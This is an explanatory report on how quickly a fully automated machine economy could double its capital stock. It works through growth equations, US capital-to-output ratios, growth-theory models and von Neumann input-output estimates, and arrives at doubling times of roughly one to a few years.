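# How fast a fully automated machine economy could double

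## What it means for a machine economy to double

In a fully automated machine economy, machines would do every physical and mental task that production needs, including making more machines. No such economy exists. Economists and engineers study the idea because human labour would no longer limit growth as it does today, and the speed of growth would instead depend on how quickly the economy could duplicate its productive equipment. Published estimates of the time this would take range from days to years.

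The capital stock is all the durable things that people or machines use in production: machines, buildings, power plants, vehicles, robots and computers. The growth rate is the continuous rate at which this stock grows, measured per year. The doubling time is how long the stock takes to double. The payback time is how long a machine or a whole sector takes to produce as much as it took to build it.

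### Why labour limits growth today

A workshop with ten machinists and ten lathes gains little from an eleventh lathe, because nobody is free to run it. A country faces the same limit, because its factories can make more lathes, trucks and furnaces but not more machinists. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attributes the low rate of investment in modern economies to this limit. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

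Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories produce about twice as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. The difficulty, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, is that a society can reinvest its output in tools and factories but not in additional workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites evidence that capital and labour are complements at present, which means that the scarcer of the two limits output. Sustained growth has therefore depended on methods that let each worker do more, and in the developed world these have improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

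Under full automation, robots and the computers that control them replace workers, and factories can make both. The existing capital stock, rather than the number of workers, then limits how fast more capital can be made. This can happen even if machines don't take over every occupation. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which machines replace labour in making capital goods while people still work in consumer services. The capital stock grows as fast as it would under full automation, but with capital's share of income at its present level of about a third, consumption would grow at only roughly a third of that rate.

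A machine economy could keep growing for a while even if people still had to do a few industrial tasks. Binder estimates that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers, because everyone released from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. This assumes that the released workers can learn that task and are willing to do it.

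### The whole system makes the copy

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, argues that a single robot probably could not copy itself, but a large set of factories could do so together. The phrase "self-replicating robots" can therefore mislead. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until together they produced all the machines they needed. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) traces part of this supply chain. Steel requires iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics; and a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. The mines and power plants at the start of the chain also require machinery.

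The number of robots can be a misleading measure of the economy's size. If the number of robots doubles while the number of power plants stays the same, many of the new robots will sit idle for lack of electricity. The economy has doubled only when mines, mills, power plants, factories and robots have all grown in the proportions that production requires.

### The one-sector equation

The simplest model treats this whole system as one lump of capital that makes more of the same lump. Let A be the yearly output per unit of capital, after subtracting the materials and energy that production uses up. Let s be the share of output that the owners reinvest, and d the share of the capital stock that wears out each year. A stock of size K then gains sAK and loses dK in a year, and its growth rate is

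g = sA − d.

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. A stock that grows at a constant rate g is e^(gt) times its starting size after t years. It doubles when e^(gt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693/g. When g is small, it is close to the yearly percentage increase, so 0.03 per year means about 3% a year. When g is large, the yearly increase is noticeably higher than g. A growth rate of 1.0 per year multiplies the stock by 2.72 in a year, rather than doubling it, because machines added in January are already producing by February.

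The equation also accounts for the labour limit. When the number of workers is fixed, A falls as each worker has more machines to tend. Eventually sA falls to d, reinvestment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops unless technology improves. Full automation holds A steady because the robotic workforce grows along with everything else.

A machine that costs 100 to build and yields 100 of output a year has an A of 1 per year and a payback time of one year. In this example, nothing wears out and the owner reinvests all the output. If that output goes to work immediately, g is 1 per year and the stock doubles in 0.69 years, a little over eight months. If the copy instead produces nothing until it is complete, the original works alone for the whole year and the stock doubles in one year, the same as the payback time.

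If 10% of the stock wears out each year, 10 of the 100 that the machine yields goes to repairs and 90 is left for growth. If instead nothing wears out but the owner consumes half the output, only 50 is left for growth.

| Case | sA − d (per year) | Doubling time if output goes to work at once | Doubling time if only complete copies work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, no wear | 1.0 | 0.69 years | 1.0 years |
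| All output reinvested, 10% wear | 0.9 | 0.77 years | 1.1 years |
| Half the output consumed, no wear | 0.5 | 1.39 years | 2.0 years |
| Half the output consumed, 10% wear | 0.4 | 1.73 years | 2.5 years |

Wear has little effect on growth when an economy reinvests all its output, but it matters much more when the economy reinvests less. If the owner reinvests only a fifth of the output, roughly the present share, the stock of the same machines with 10% wear grows at 0.1 per year and takes about seven years to double. Reinvesting a tenth only replaces what wears out, so the stock does not grow. Most real capital falls between the two right-hand columns, since a machine tool can start work soon after delivery, while a half-built power plant produces nothing. Long construction delays lengthen the doubling time.

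Engineering does not determine s, the share of output that is reinvested. Binder expects countries and companies that own the machines to reinvest most of the output to keep up with one another. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) is more cautious. It says military rivalry would raise reinvestment, while attractive new consumer goods, or a fear that there may be no future worth saving for, would lower it.

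### Whether output keeps pace with capital

The equation assumes that doubling the capital stock doubles output, however large the stock is. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls this assumption a knife edge. If output rises even slightly less than in proportion to capital, diminishing returns eventually bring growth down to ordinary rates. If it rises slightly more than in proportion, the model predicts infinite output in finite time. On this view, the forecasts of explosive growth result from the model's special form.

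The objection is mathematically correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of the shortfall and the number of doublings. Land and natural resources are the obvious inputs that machines cannot multiply, and Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%. If output grows as capital to the power 0.95, each doubling of the stock lowers A by about 3.4%. After ten doublings, a thousandfold expansion, A has fallen by 29%, and the fully reinvesting machine economy with 10% wear doubles in 1.14 years instead of 0.77. That is still far faster than 3% growth. With a shortfall four times as large (a power of 0.8), A would fall to a quarter of its starting value over the same expansion, and the objection would matter much earlier.

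This calculation assumes that enough extra machinery can always make up for scarcer resources. If production cannot do without something in fixed supply, growth stops when that supply is fully in use. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, and note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But a factor of 5,000 is only a little more than twelve doublings, which could happen soon at the speeds under discussion. Resource limits of this kind cap how many times the economy can double, but are much less useful for estimating how long the early doublings take.

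### Three meanings of "how fast"

An estimate of the doubling time may refer to the first doubling after full automation, the steady rate with fixed technology, or the fastest rate that any technology could allow. People often compare these estimates as if they measured the same thing.

The first doubling starts from the factories that exist when automation arrives. US factories mostly serve consumers and make too little machinery and raw metal for rapid self-copying, so the economy has to change what it produces before it can grow at full speed. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* uses energy output as its best single measure of economic size. It finds that energy output would take about four years to double if equipment ran the same hours as it does now, and a little under two years to double again.

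Once the economy's composition has settled, every part grows at the same rate and each doubling takes the same time, as long as production methods don't change. The one-sector equation describes this steady rate. In a model with many industries, the fastest steady rate possible with given production methods is the von Neumann growth rate, which requires owners to reinvest all output. Binder estimates from US industrial statistics that output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if owners reinvest half.

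The fastest rate that any technology could allow depends on machines that nobody has yet designed, for which A may be far higher than for any present factory. Forethought suggests doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Flies show that a physical system with a brain can copy itself that quickly, but not that a system able to make steel, chips and power plants can.

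Better technology would raise an economy's growth from the steady rate towards that ceiling. If machines become twice as easy to make, A doubles, and if they don't wear out, the growth rate doubles too. Based on how costs have fallen with cumulative production in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. This growth is faster than exponential. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next.

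The doubling time also depends on which quantity is measured. In the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the number of robots grows from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, which takes many doublings, while energy output doubles about once. The number of robots can therefore double quickly early in the process even if the economy as a whole takes much longer to double.

### How fast things double now

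In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At those rates world output would double in 20 to 23 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than twenty times as fast.

The number of robots grows faster than output does. Forethought reported in 2025 that the latest doubling of the world's robots had taken six years. The newest count, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, is 5 million industrial robots in 2025. That is 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. If the stock kept growing 9% a year, it would double in about eight years.

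Some new robots only replace those that wear out. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, about 13% of the 4,664,000 that IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) counted in use the year before. The stock grew by only 9%, so robots equal to roughly 4% of the earlier total must have gone out of service. IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, yearly installations would double in about ten years.

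Some individual products have grown much faster than this. Forethought cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which at times doubled about every two years, and 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chip production doubles roughly every year. These industries could draw workers, materials and electricity from the rest of the economy as they grew, but an economy that doubles as a whole has to produce all of these itself.

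## Doubling times from the ratio of capital to output

The simplest economic estimate needs only two figures from the national accounts, the value of an industry's capital and the value the industry adds in a year. Value added is the industry's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials, energy and services. Capital divided by yearly value added gives the payback time. The inverse, yearly value added per unit of capital, is the A of the one-sector equation.

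### The estimate for US manufacturing

Forethought applied this method to US manufacturing, using data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In 2022, the sector had $5.4 trillion of capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, which gives a payback time of about two years. Workers account for very roughly half of the costs, but Forethought expected running around the clock to more than make up for this. It also guessed that superhumanly capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and settled on "roughly 1 year or less". The same note concludes with a longer doubling time of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

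The published calculation contains two slips. First, Forethought gives both amounts in billions of dollars, but they must be trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a commercial copy of Bureau of Economic Analysis tables, puts manufacturers' fixed assets at $5,464 billion in 2022. The Bureau's *Real Value Added by Industry* gives value added of $2,281 billion for that year in 2017 prices. A figure of $2.6 trillion in 2022 prices would mean that prices had risen about 14% in five years, which is plausible. Second, Forethought's summary table inverts the formula for the doubling time. Value added divided by capital is 0.48 per year, which is a growth rate. The two-year result comes from dividing capital by value added.

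The doubling time is also two years if new machines can't start producing until a complete copy of the existing stock is finished. If each new machine starts producing as soon as it is built, the stock doubles in 0.693/0.48, or about 1.4 years.

Some of that output has to replace worn-out equipment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *National income without capital consumption adjustment* puts manufacturing income at $2,191 billion in 2022. This is roughly value added minus depreciation, although the depreciation comes from companies' accounts and doesn't reflect the current cost of replacing their equipment. On this measure the growth rate falls to 0.41 per year and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years. If instead 10% of the stock wore out each year, the doubling time would be 1.8 years. In 2023, income was $2,305 billion and capital was $5,679 billion, which again gives a doubling time of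 1.7 years.

### The same calculation for the whole economy

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* values all US fixed assets at $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024. Trammell and Korinek put that year's gross domestic product at $29 trillion. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a payback time of about 3.2 years. If owners reinvested all output, the stock would double in 2.2 years if nothing wore out, or in 2.6 years if 5% of it wore out each year. The 5% rate is an assumption, lower than the 10% for factories because buildings outlast machines.

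| Capital | Payback time before wear | Doubling time before wear | Doubling time after wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing, 2022 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Whole US economy, 2024 | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |

The whole economy is slower because much of its capital doesn't make goods. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2025) show that structures made up $73.5 trillion of the 2024 total, or 80%, including houses, offices, shops and roads as well as factories and power plants. Manufacturers owned only about 6% of all fixed assets in 2023. Hotels and other accommodation businesses had $588 billion of fixed assets, compared with $341 billion for machinery manufacturers. Private fixed assets came to $68.1 trillion in 2023, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, leaving about $20 trillion owned by governments.

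A machine economy focused on growth would have little reason to double its houses and hotels. A calculation that leaves them out of the capital stock also has to subtract their earnings from output, because gross domestic product includes rents and hotel bills. Factories, power lines and roads have to stay in the capital stock, since robots need them.

### What the manufacturing ratio leaves out

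Manufacturers buy ore, electricity, transport and services from other industries, and the $5.4 trillion excludes the mines, power plants and railways that supply them. In 2022 manufacturers delivered goods worth $5.063 trillion to buyers outside the sector, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Manufacturing Sector* series. Manufacturers' own value added was $2.6 trillion, so nearly half the value of those goods came from outside suppliers, at home or abroad.

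Because the whole supply chain has to grow together, the payback time should be an average over the chain. If suppliers have the same payback time as the whole economy, 3.2 years, the average is 2.6 years and the doubling time, ignoring wear, rises from 1.4 to 1.8 years. This correction is rough, because the economy-wide ratio includes housing, while mines and power plants may need more capital than the average business. Fixed assets also exclude stocks of raw materials and half-finished goods, which would have to double too.

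Manufacturers paid their workers $1,254 billion in 2022, or 48% of value added, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees*, so Forethought's estimate of "half" for labour's share is about right. The machines that replace these workers are capital too. If they cost half a year's pay, they add about $0.6 trillion to the capital stock, and the doubling time before wear rises from 1.4 to 1.6 years. If they cost two years' pay, it rises to 2.1 years. The doubling time depends on robot prices, which can't be worked out from the capital-to-output ratio.

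If running equipment through nights and weekends raised its output by 50%, the payback time would fall by a third. But many refineries, steel mills and chip plants already run day and night, so their output would rise less, and machines that run longer hours wear out sooner.

The adjustment for AI management is the largest and least certain. Forethought notes elsewhere that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and the best workers up to twice as productive as their colleagues. Those comparisons don't show that a factory could get two to four times as much from the same equipment. A well-run company may need fewer workers per machine, which matters little once labour is abundant. More output from each furnace, lathe and power plant, or cheaper designs for them, would shorten the doubling time. Without this adjustment, the manufacturing figures support a doubling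 time of one and a half to two years rather than one year or less.

The method also treats a dollar of any manufactured product as a dollar of new factory, but much of the sector makes things a machine economy would not need for growth. Chemical manufacturers, which include drug companies, held 27% of manufacturing capital in 2022, while machinery makers held 6%. A patented medicine can sell for far more than it costs to produce, so its value added is a poor guide to how many machine tools the same effort could have made. The capital figure is also distorted because the Bureau counts research and software as fixed assets. These are expensive to create but cost almost nothing to copy, so a growing machine economy would not need to pay for them again at each doubling.

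Depreciation can make the payback time look too short. The Bureau subtracts depreciation when it values equipment, so an ageing press may appear in the accounts at half its original price while still stamping parts at nearly full speed, but a new copy costs the full price. If the average asset is valued at 60% of the cost of a new one, and all assets still produce at full speed, the two-year payback time becomes about three and a half years. New equipment would need less replacement in its early years, which offsets part of the difference.

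### Growth theory when machines replace workers

In growth theory, the ratio of capital to output can determine how fast a whole economy grows if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above one. This elasticity measures how readily producers can use machines in place of workers. Above one, extra machines could make up for missing workers well enough for the economy to grow by adding capital alone, even if the two were not perfect substitutes. Machines and workers are complements today, so the elasticity is at most one. Trammell and Korinek see no sign of an elasticity above one in economic data up to 2025, including data on the supply chains for robots and computers.

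Hanson built an early model of such a transition in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output depends on general technology and three inputs, each raised to a fixed power: labour (0.25), computers (0.02) and all other capital (0.5). The powers add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only about 71%. The missing 0.23 acts like the power on a fourth input that nobody can increase, such as land.

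At first people do all the labour. Once computers are cheap enough, intelligent machines take it over, and their number can grow as fast as investors want to pay for them. The steady growth rate in both periods is

g = (t + ah + cp) / (1 − b − c),

where t is the growth rate of general technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. The letters a, b and c stand for the powers on human labour, other capital and computers. Hanson sets t at 1% and h at 1.5% a year and lets computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35% a year.

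Before the transition, a is 0.25 and c is 0.02, and output grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, a falls to zero and c rises to 0.27, because computers do the work that people did. Output then grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If people keep a few jobs, so that a falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

Hanson's 18 months is close to the manufacturing estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the growth comes from different sources. Nearly all the growth in his model comes from cheaper computers, while the manufacturing estimate holds technology fixed and relies on reinvesting all output. If computer prices stopped falling, Hanson's formula would give growth of 0.01/0.23, or 4.3% a year, no faster than before full automation. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, output would double in about 2.8 years.

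The result is also sensitive to diminishing returns. When Hanson raises all three powers by a fifth and lowers the growth of general technology to keep the starting growth rate about the same, the doubling time after the transition drops below six months, because the denominator shrinks from 0.23 to less than 0.08. He calls his main figures conservative because faster growth in his basic model does not speed up technology. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering labour's power from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 no steady growth rate exists. Nobody can measure labour's power that precisely, so this variant is a poor guide to actual speeds. Hanson also assumes throughout that capital never wears out and that new capital is ready as soon as investors pay for it, and both assumptions favour fast growth.

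Trammell and Korinek give fixed inputs a much smaller role. In their model with land, which stands for all natural resources, land receives a constant share f of income. When machines can replace labour, the long-run growth rate is

g = t / f.

At present, both labour and land hold back growth, and capital's share of income is 33%, so f is effectively 0.67 and each 1% of technological progress produces 1.5% growth. Full automation leaves only land fixed, and if f is then 0.05, the same 1% of progress produces 20% growth a year, with output doubling about every three and a half years. Hanson's model without cheaper computers follows the same formula with f at 0.23, which is why its growth is much slower.

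The economy eventually settles at that 20% rate, after capital has become abundant and land scarce, but it grows faster at first. If the whole machine economy matched manufacturing's 0.48 of annual output per unit of capital, with 10% wear a year and full reinvestment, its capital stock would initially grow at 38% a year. With a land share of 5%, the capital stock would have to multiply more than ten-thousandfold, through at least thirteen doublings, before scarce land slowed its growth to 20% a year. Improvements in technology would delay that slowdown.

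## The fastest growth that input-output tables allow

Input-output tables cover the mines, power plants and railways that factories depend on, which manufacturing's ratio of capital to output leaves out. They list how much each industry buys from every other in a year, such as how much steel carmakers buy and how much electricity steelmakers buy. Economists can combine them with figures for the equipment each industry owns to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which the whole system can expand.

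The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the tables. The process takes years, so the latest detailed set covers 2017.

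### From purchases to a growth rate

If an economy has no consumers and no foreign trade, its products have only three uses. Industries use some of them up in making other things, install some in place of worn-out equipment, and add the rest to the capital stock:

output = intermediate inputs + replacement of wear + new capital.

With many industries growing at the same rate, the balance becomes

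(I − A − D)x = λBx.

- x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry.
- A contains the intermediate inputs: how much of each product an industry uses up to make one unit of its own.
- D contains the replacement of wear: how much of each product an industry needs to replace worn-out equipment, per unit of output.
- B contains the capital: how much of each product an industry must have installed to make one unit a year.
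- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged when multiplied by it.
- λ is the growth rate, per year.

The left side is what remains of each product after production and repairs use some of it. The right side is the new capital that growth requires. An economy growing at 0.5 per year must add equipment at a yearly rate of half its existing stock.

If every industry depends on every other, directly or through its suppliers, the Perron–Frobenius theorem from matrix algebra guarantees that exactly one value of λ, with one mix of positive outputs, balances the equation. This λ is the von Neumann growth rate, and 1/λ is the payback time of the entire supply chain. Industries that sell only to consumers drop out of the calculation because no producer needs what they make.

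The mathematician John von Neumann's own model is more general because it allows a product to be made in several ways and a process to make several products at once. It also yields prices at which every process in use earns the same return on capital, equal to the growth rate.

An economy that contains a self-sufficient group of industries can have more than one steady growth rate. *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model* (Hamburger, Thompson and Weil, 1966) gives the example of a group that produces only rabbits. If rabbits multiply faster than everything else, a search for the highest growth rate will find the rabbits' rate, even if the planner wanted other goods.

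### An example with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and materials. Making one machine a year takes one installed machine and 0.3 units of materials. Making one unit of materials a year takes two installed machines.

If the economy makes 1,000 machines a year, it needs 1,000 machines to build them and 300 units of materials. Those materials require another 600 machines. The whole stock is therefore 1,600 machines, and it produces 1,000 more each year, so

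λ = 1,000 / 1,600 = 1 / (1 + 0.3 × 2) = 0.625 per year.

The economy doubles in 0.693/0.625 = 1.1 years. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, 160 of the 1,000 new machines are replacements, so the growth rate falls to 0.525 and the doubling time rises to 1.3 years.

The machine industry alone has a payback time of one year, because 1,000 machines build 1,000 machines. Including its supplier raises the payback time to 1.6 years. The same 1,600 machines also grow more slowly if the owner divides them differently between the two industries:

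| Machines making machines | Machines making materials | New machines per year | Growth rate without wear (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 0.625 |
| 800 | 800 | 800 | 0.50 |
| 1,200 | 400 | 667 | 0.42 |

In the second row, the economy makes more materials than it can use. In the third, a shortage of materials leaves almost half of the machine-building equipment idle.

This example also gives the prices in von Neumann's model. If a unit of materials costs as much as 1.25 machines, the machine industry spends the equivalent of 375 machines on materials and keeps 625, a return of 62.5% on its 1,000 machines. The materials industry earns the equivalent of 375 machines on its 600, also a return of 62.5%.

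### Applying the model to the United States

Binder carried out this calculation for 398 US industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which he revised on 9 May 2026. He took intermediate inputs from the 2017 tables. For capital, he combined figures for the equipment and structures of about 70 broader industry groups with a breakdown of that capital into roughly 60 types, such as trucks, computers and factory buildings. Wear differs by type, at 10–20% a year for most equipment and 2–4% for structures.

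This avoids several faults of the simple manufacturing ratio by leaving out research and software and including suppliers. Binder also adds $7.1 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities that private industry relies on, raising the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

The results depend heavily on utilisation, meaning how much of the time, and how fully, industries run their equipment. Binder uses a Census Bureau survey of factories and other data on mines, utilities and construction to compare four levels:

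- Current: plants run as they do now.
- Full production: plants work at full capacity within their existing shifts.
- Emergency: plants run day and night, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.
- Round the clock: every plant runs all 168 hours of the week and never stops.

Running equipment for more hours reduces the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, so the entries in B shrink. The entries in A stay the same, because a ton of steel takes the same amount of ore whatever the hour. Construction could gain a lot, since its equipment now runs about 40 hours a week. Binder expects a machine economy to run somewhere between the emergency level and the round-the-clock maximum.

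The table gives the growth rate per year as he adds each cost in turn.

| Costs included | Current | Full production | Emergency | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing added | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel added | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays added | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption added | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

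With free labour, the economy doubles in 1.1 years at current utilisation and in six months if it runs round the clock. Once robots, computing, mining and delays are accounted for, it doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in about nine months round the clock. These figures assume that equipment wears out with age, regardless of how heavily it is used. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the growth rate with free labour would be about 0.025 lower at emergency utilisation and 0.09 lower round the clock.

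No row includes new technology beyond what automation requires. Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion from growth theory, which is that automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, while automating only research might not.

### The cost of replacing workers

To price the replacements for human workers, Binder adds two industries to the original 398, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. A $30,000 robot working almost nonstop does the work of about four full-time employees earning $70,000 a year each. Replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work therefore takes about 10 cents' worth of robot.

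Robots and office software both need computing. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers in this model. That adds another 5 cents of capital per dollar of yearly wages. At these prices, replacing workers lowers growth only from 0.61 to 0.56 at current utilisation.

The number of workers per server is very uncertain. It rests on Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. Binder therefore tests a case in which robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needs ten times as much computing:

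| Utilisation | Doubling time at central costs | Doubling time at tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full production | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Emergency | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Round the clock | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

In Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in these robot and computing costs cuts the growth rate by more than 40% at every level of utilisation. This doesn't support his later claim that such an increase would not change the rate significantly. Even so, the economy would still double far faster than today's.

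### Mines, fuel and electricity

A growing economy has to dig deeper and process poorer ores, so each ton of material takes more equipment. Binder tests this effect by multiplying the capital that mining needs. At emergency utilisation, with robots and computing included, growth falls from 0.79 to about 0.70 if all mining and drilling needs twice as much capital, and to 0.50 if it needs five times as much.

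Metals account for little of this. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining roughly as much again. Binder estimates that the copper content of newly mined ore would fall from about 0.5% to 0.37%, and that mining each ton would take 1.4 times as much capital. In an economy ten times the size of today's, it would take about 3.3 times as much capital as now, although aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Iron is plentiful at any size he considers. He finds that scarcer metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

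Oil is a much tighter limit. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable, and Binder estimates that expanding the economy fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would badly damage the climate.

Binder therefore models an economy that runs entirely on electricity, without fossil fuels. With 2023 technology, the growth rate at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.48 if nuclear plants supply all the power, and to 0.37 if solar panels with four hours of battery storage do. The economy then doubles in 1.4 to 1.9 years, not counting any delays. With the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate rises to 0.50 for nuclear and 0.45 for solar.

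The doubling of mining capital in the main results is meant to cover the switch away from fossil fuels as well as poorer ores, but it lowers growth only to 0.70. The headline rate of 0.59 is therefore optimistic for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels and keeps today's technology. That rate also includes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures, and longer delays would lower it.

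### The industries that expand

The fastest-growing mix of industries is very different from the present one. Binder gives each industry's share of output at current prices:

| Industry | Multiple of present share | Share now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16 | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 11 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4 | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 5.8 | 1.1% | 6.4% |
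| Construction | 4.1 | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4 | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | – | 0.5% |

Machinery grows most because every industry needs it, including the machinery industry itself. Robots and data centres together make up less than 2% of output, even though they do all the work that people do now. The mix of industries is broad, so the calculated growth rate is unlikely to be that of a small self-sufficient group growing alone, like the rabbits.

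An economy with a different mix of industries has to change its mix before it can grow this fast. The change is usually worthwhile if the planner looks far enough ahead, a result called the turnpike theorem. A driver on a long trip may save time by going out of the way to reach a motorway, or turnpike, and leaving it near the destination. Similarly, a planner who wants as many houses as possible in 20 years should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to houses near the end.

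Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, proved a strong version of the theorem for input-output models in which each industry can choose among several production methods, along with a matching result for prices. The theorem explains why the von Neumann rate matters for an economy that starts with the wrong mix, but the transition to the right mix can take years.

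### How consumption slows growth

All of these rates except the last row of Binder's results assume that owners reinvest everything. For that row he uses a standard economic model of saving, named after Frank Ramsey, in which

g = (λ − ρ) / η.

Here λ is the von Neumann growth rate and g is the growth that remains after consumption. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value consumption a year from now than consumption today. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ or η is high, people consume more now and the economy grows more slowly.

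Binder's results match a ρ of 10% a year and an η of 1.5. With round-the-clock operation, these values reduce the growth rate from 0.95 to 0.57 a year and lengthen the doubling time from about nine months to 1.2 years. At emergency utilisation, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, and the economy takes 2.2 years to double instead of 1.2.

Published estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which, with the same discount rate, gives doubling times of 1.4 to 2.8 years at emergency utilisation. The discount rate could be much higher if people feared a war or another catastrophe that would wipe out their investments. With a discount rate of 30% a year and η at 1.5, the doubling time would be about 3.6 years.

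Even the slower growth in Binder's last row would require people to save much more than they do today. Owners would have to reinvest 51% to 60% of output after replacing what wears out. If they reinvested only a fifth, growth at emergency utilisation would be about 0.12 per year and the economy would take almost six years to double.

The Ramsey model describes a single planner with no rivals, but competition could raise saving. Binder compares two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at 0.8 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces 2.2 times as much as the second after two years.

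### Checks against other tables

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), using 2018 data for 45 industries. He set aside the results for Ireland, where multinational companies book profits that they earn elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look unreliable. The remaining growth rates run from 0.39 per year in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (one year). The average is 0.54, the same as the US result from this smaller table.

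The one-year doubling is therefore unlikely to come from some peculiarity of American industry. Comparing countries can't reveal errors that all the national figures share, such as a method of valuing capital that undervalues equipment. The model also treats each country as a closed economy, so a small country that imports most of its machinery appears to make everything at home.

Older US tables give higher rates. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder finds that the free-labour rate has more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. That saved money when labour was expensive, but it would slow growth in an economy where labour was almost free.

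Others applied von Neumann's model to real economies decades ago. Hamburger and colleagues used US tables for 1919, 1929, 1939 and 1947, condensed to nine industries. They wanted a better measure of an economy's capability than gross national product, which measures actual output. Murakami, Tokoyama and Tsukui applied turnpike theory to Japan in *Efficient paths of accumulation and the turnpike of the Japanese economy* (1970). These studies are precedents for the method, but they don't independently test the one-year doubling time for an automated economy.

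### Averages, prices and customers

Each industry in the tables is an average over many products, and the average may not represent what a growing machine economy needs. Using it can make the growth estimate too high or too low. In the two-industry example, suppose there are two kinds of materials. The first requires one machine for each unit made per year and the second requires three, for an average of two. The average gives growth of 0.625 per year, but growth is 0.53 if machine builders need only the second kind and 0.77 if they need only the first.

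More detailed US tables give a higher estimate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives a free-labour rate of 0.57 with 71 industries and 0.61 with 398. The comparison is reassuring about intermediate inputs but less so about capital, because the larger table still uses capital-to-output ratios from about 70 groups. Patented drugs, for example, can make the whole chemicals group appear to need little capital to expand. A broad average could also hide a scarce product such as an advanced chip.

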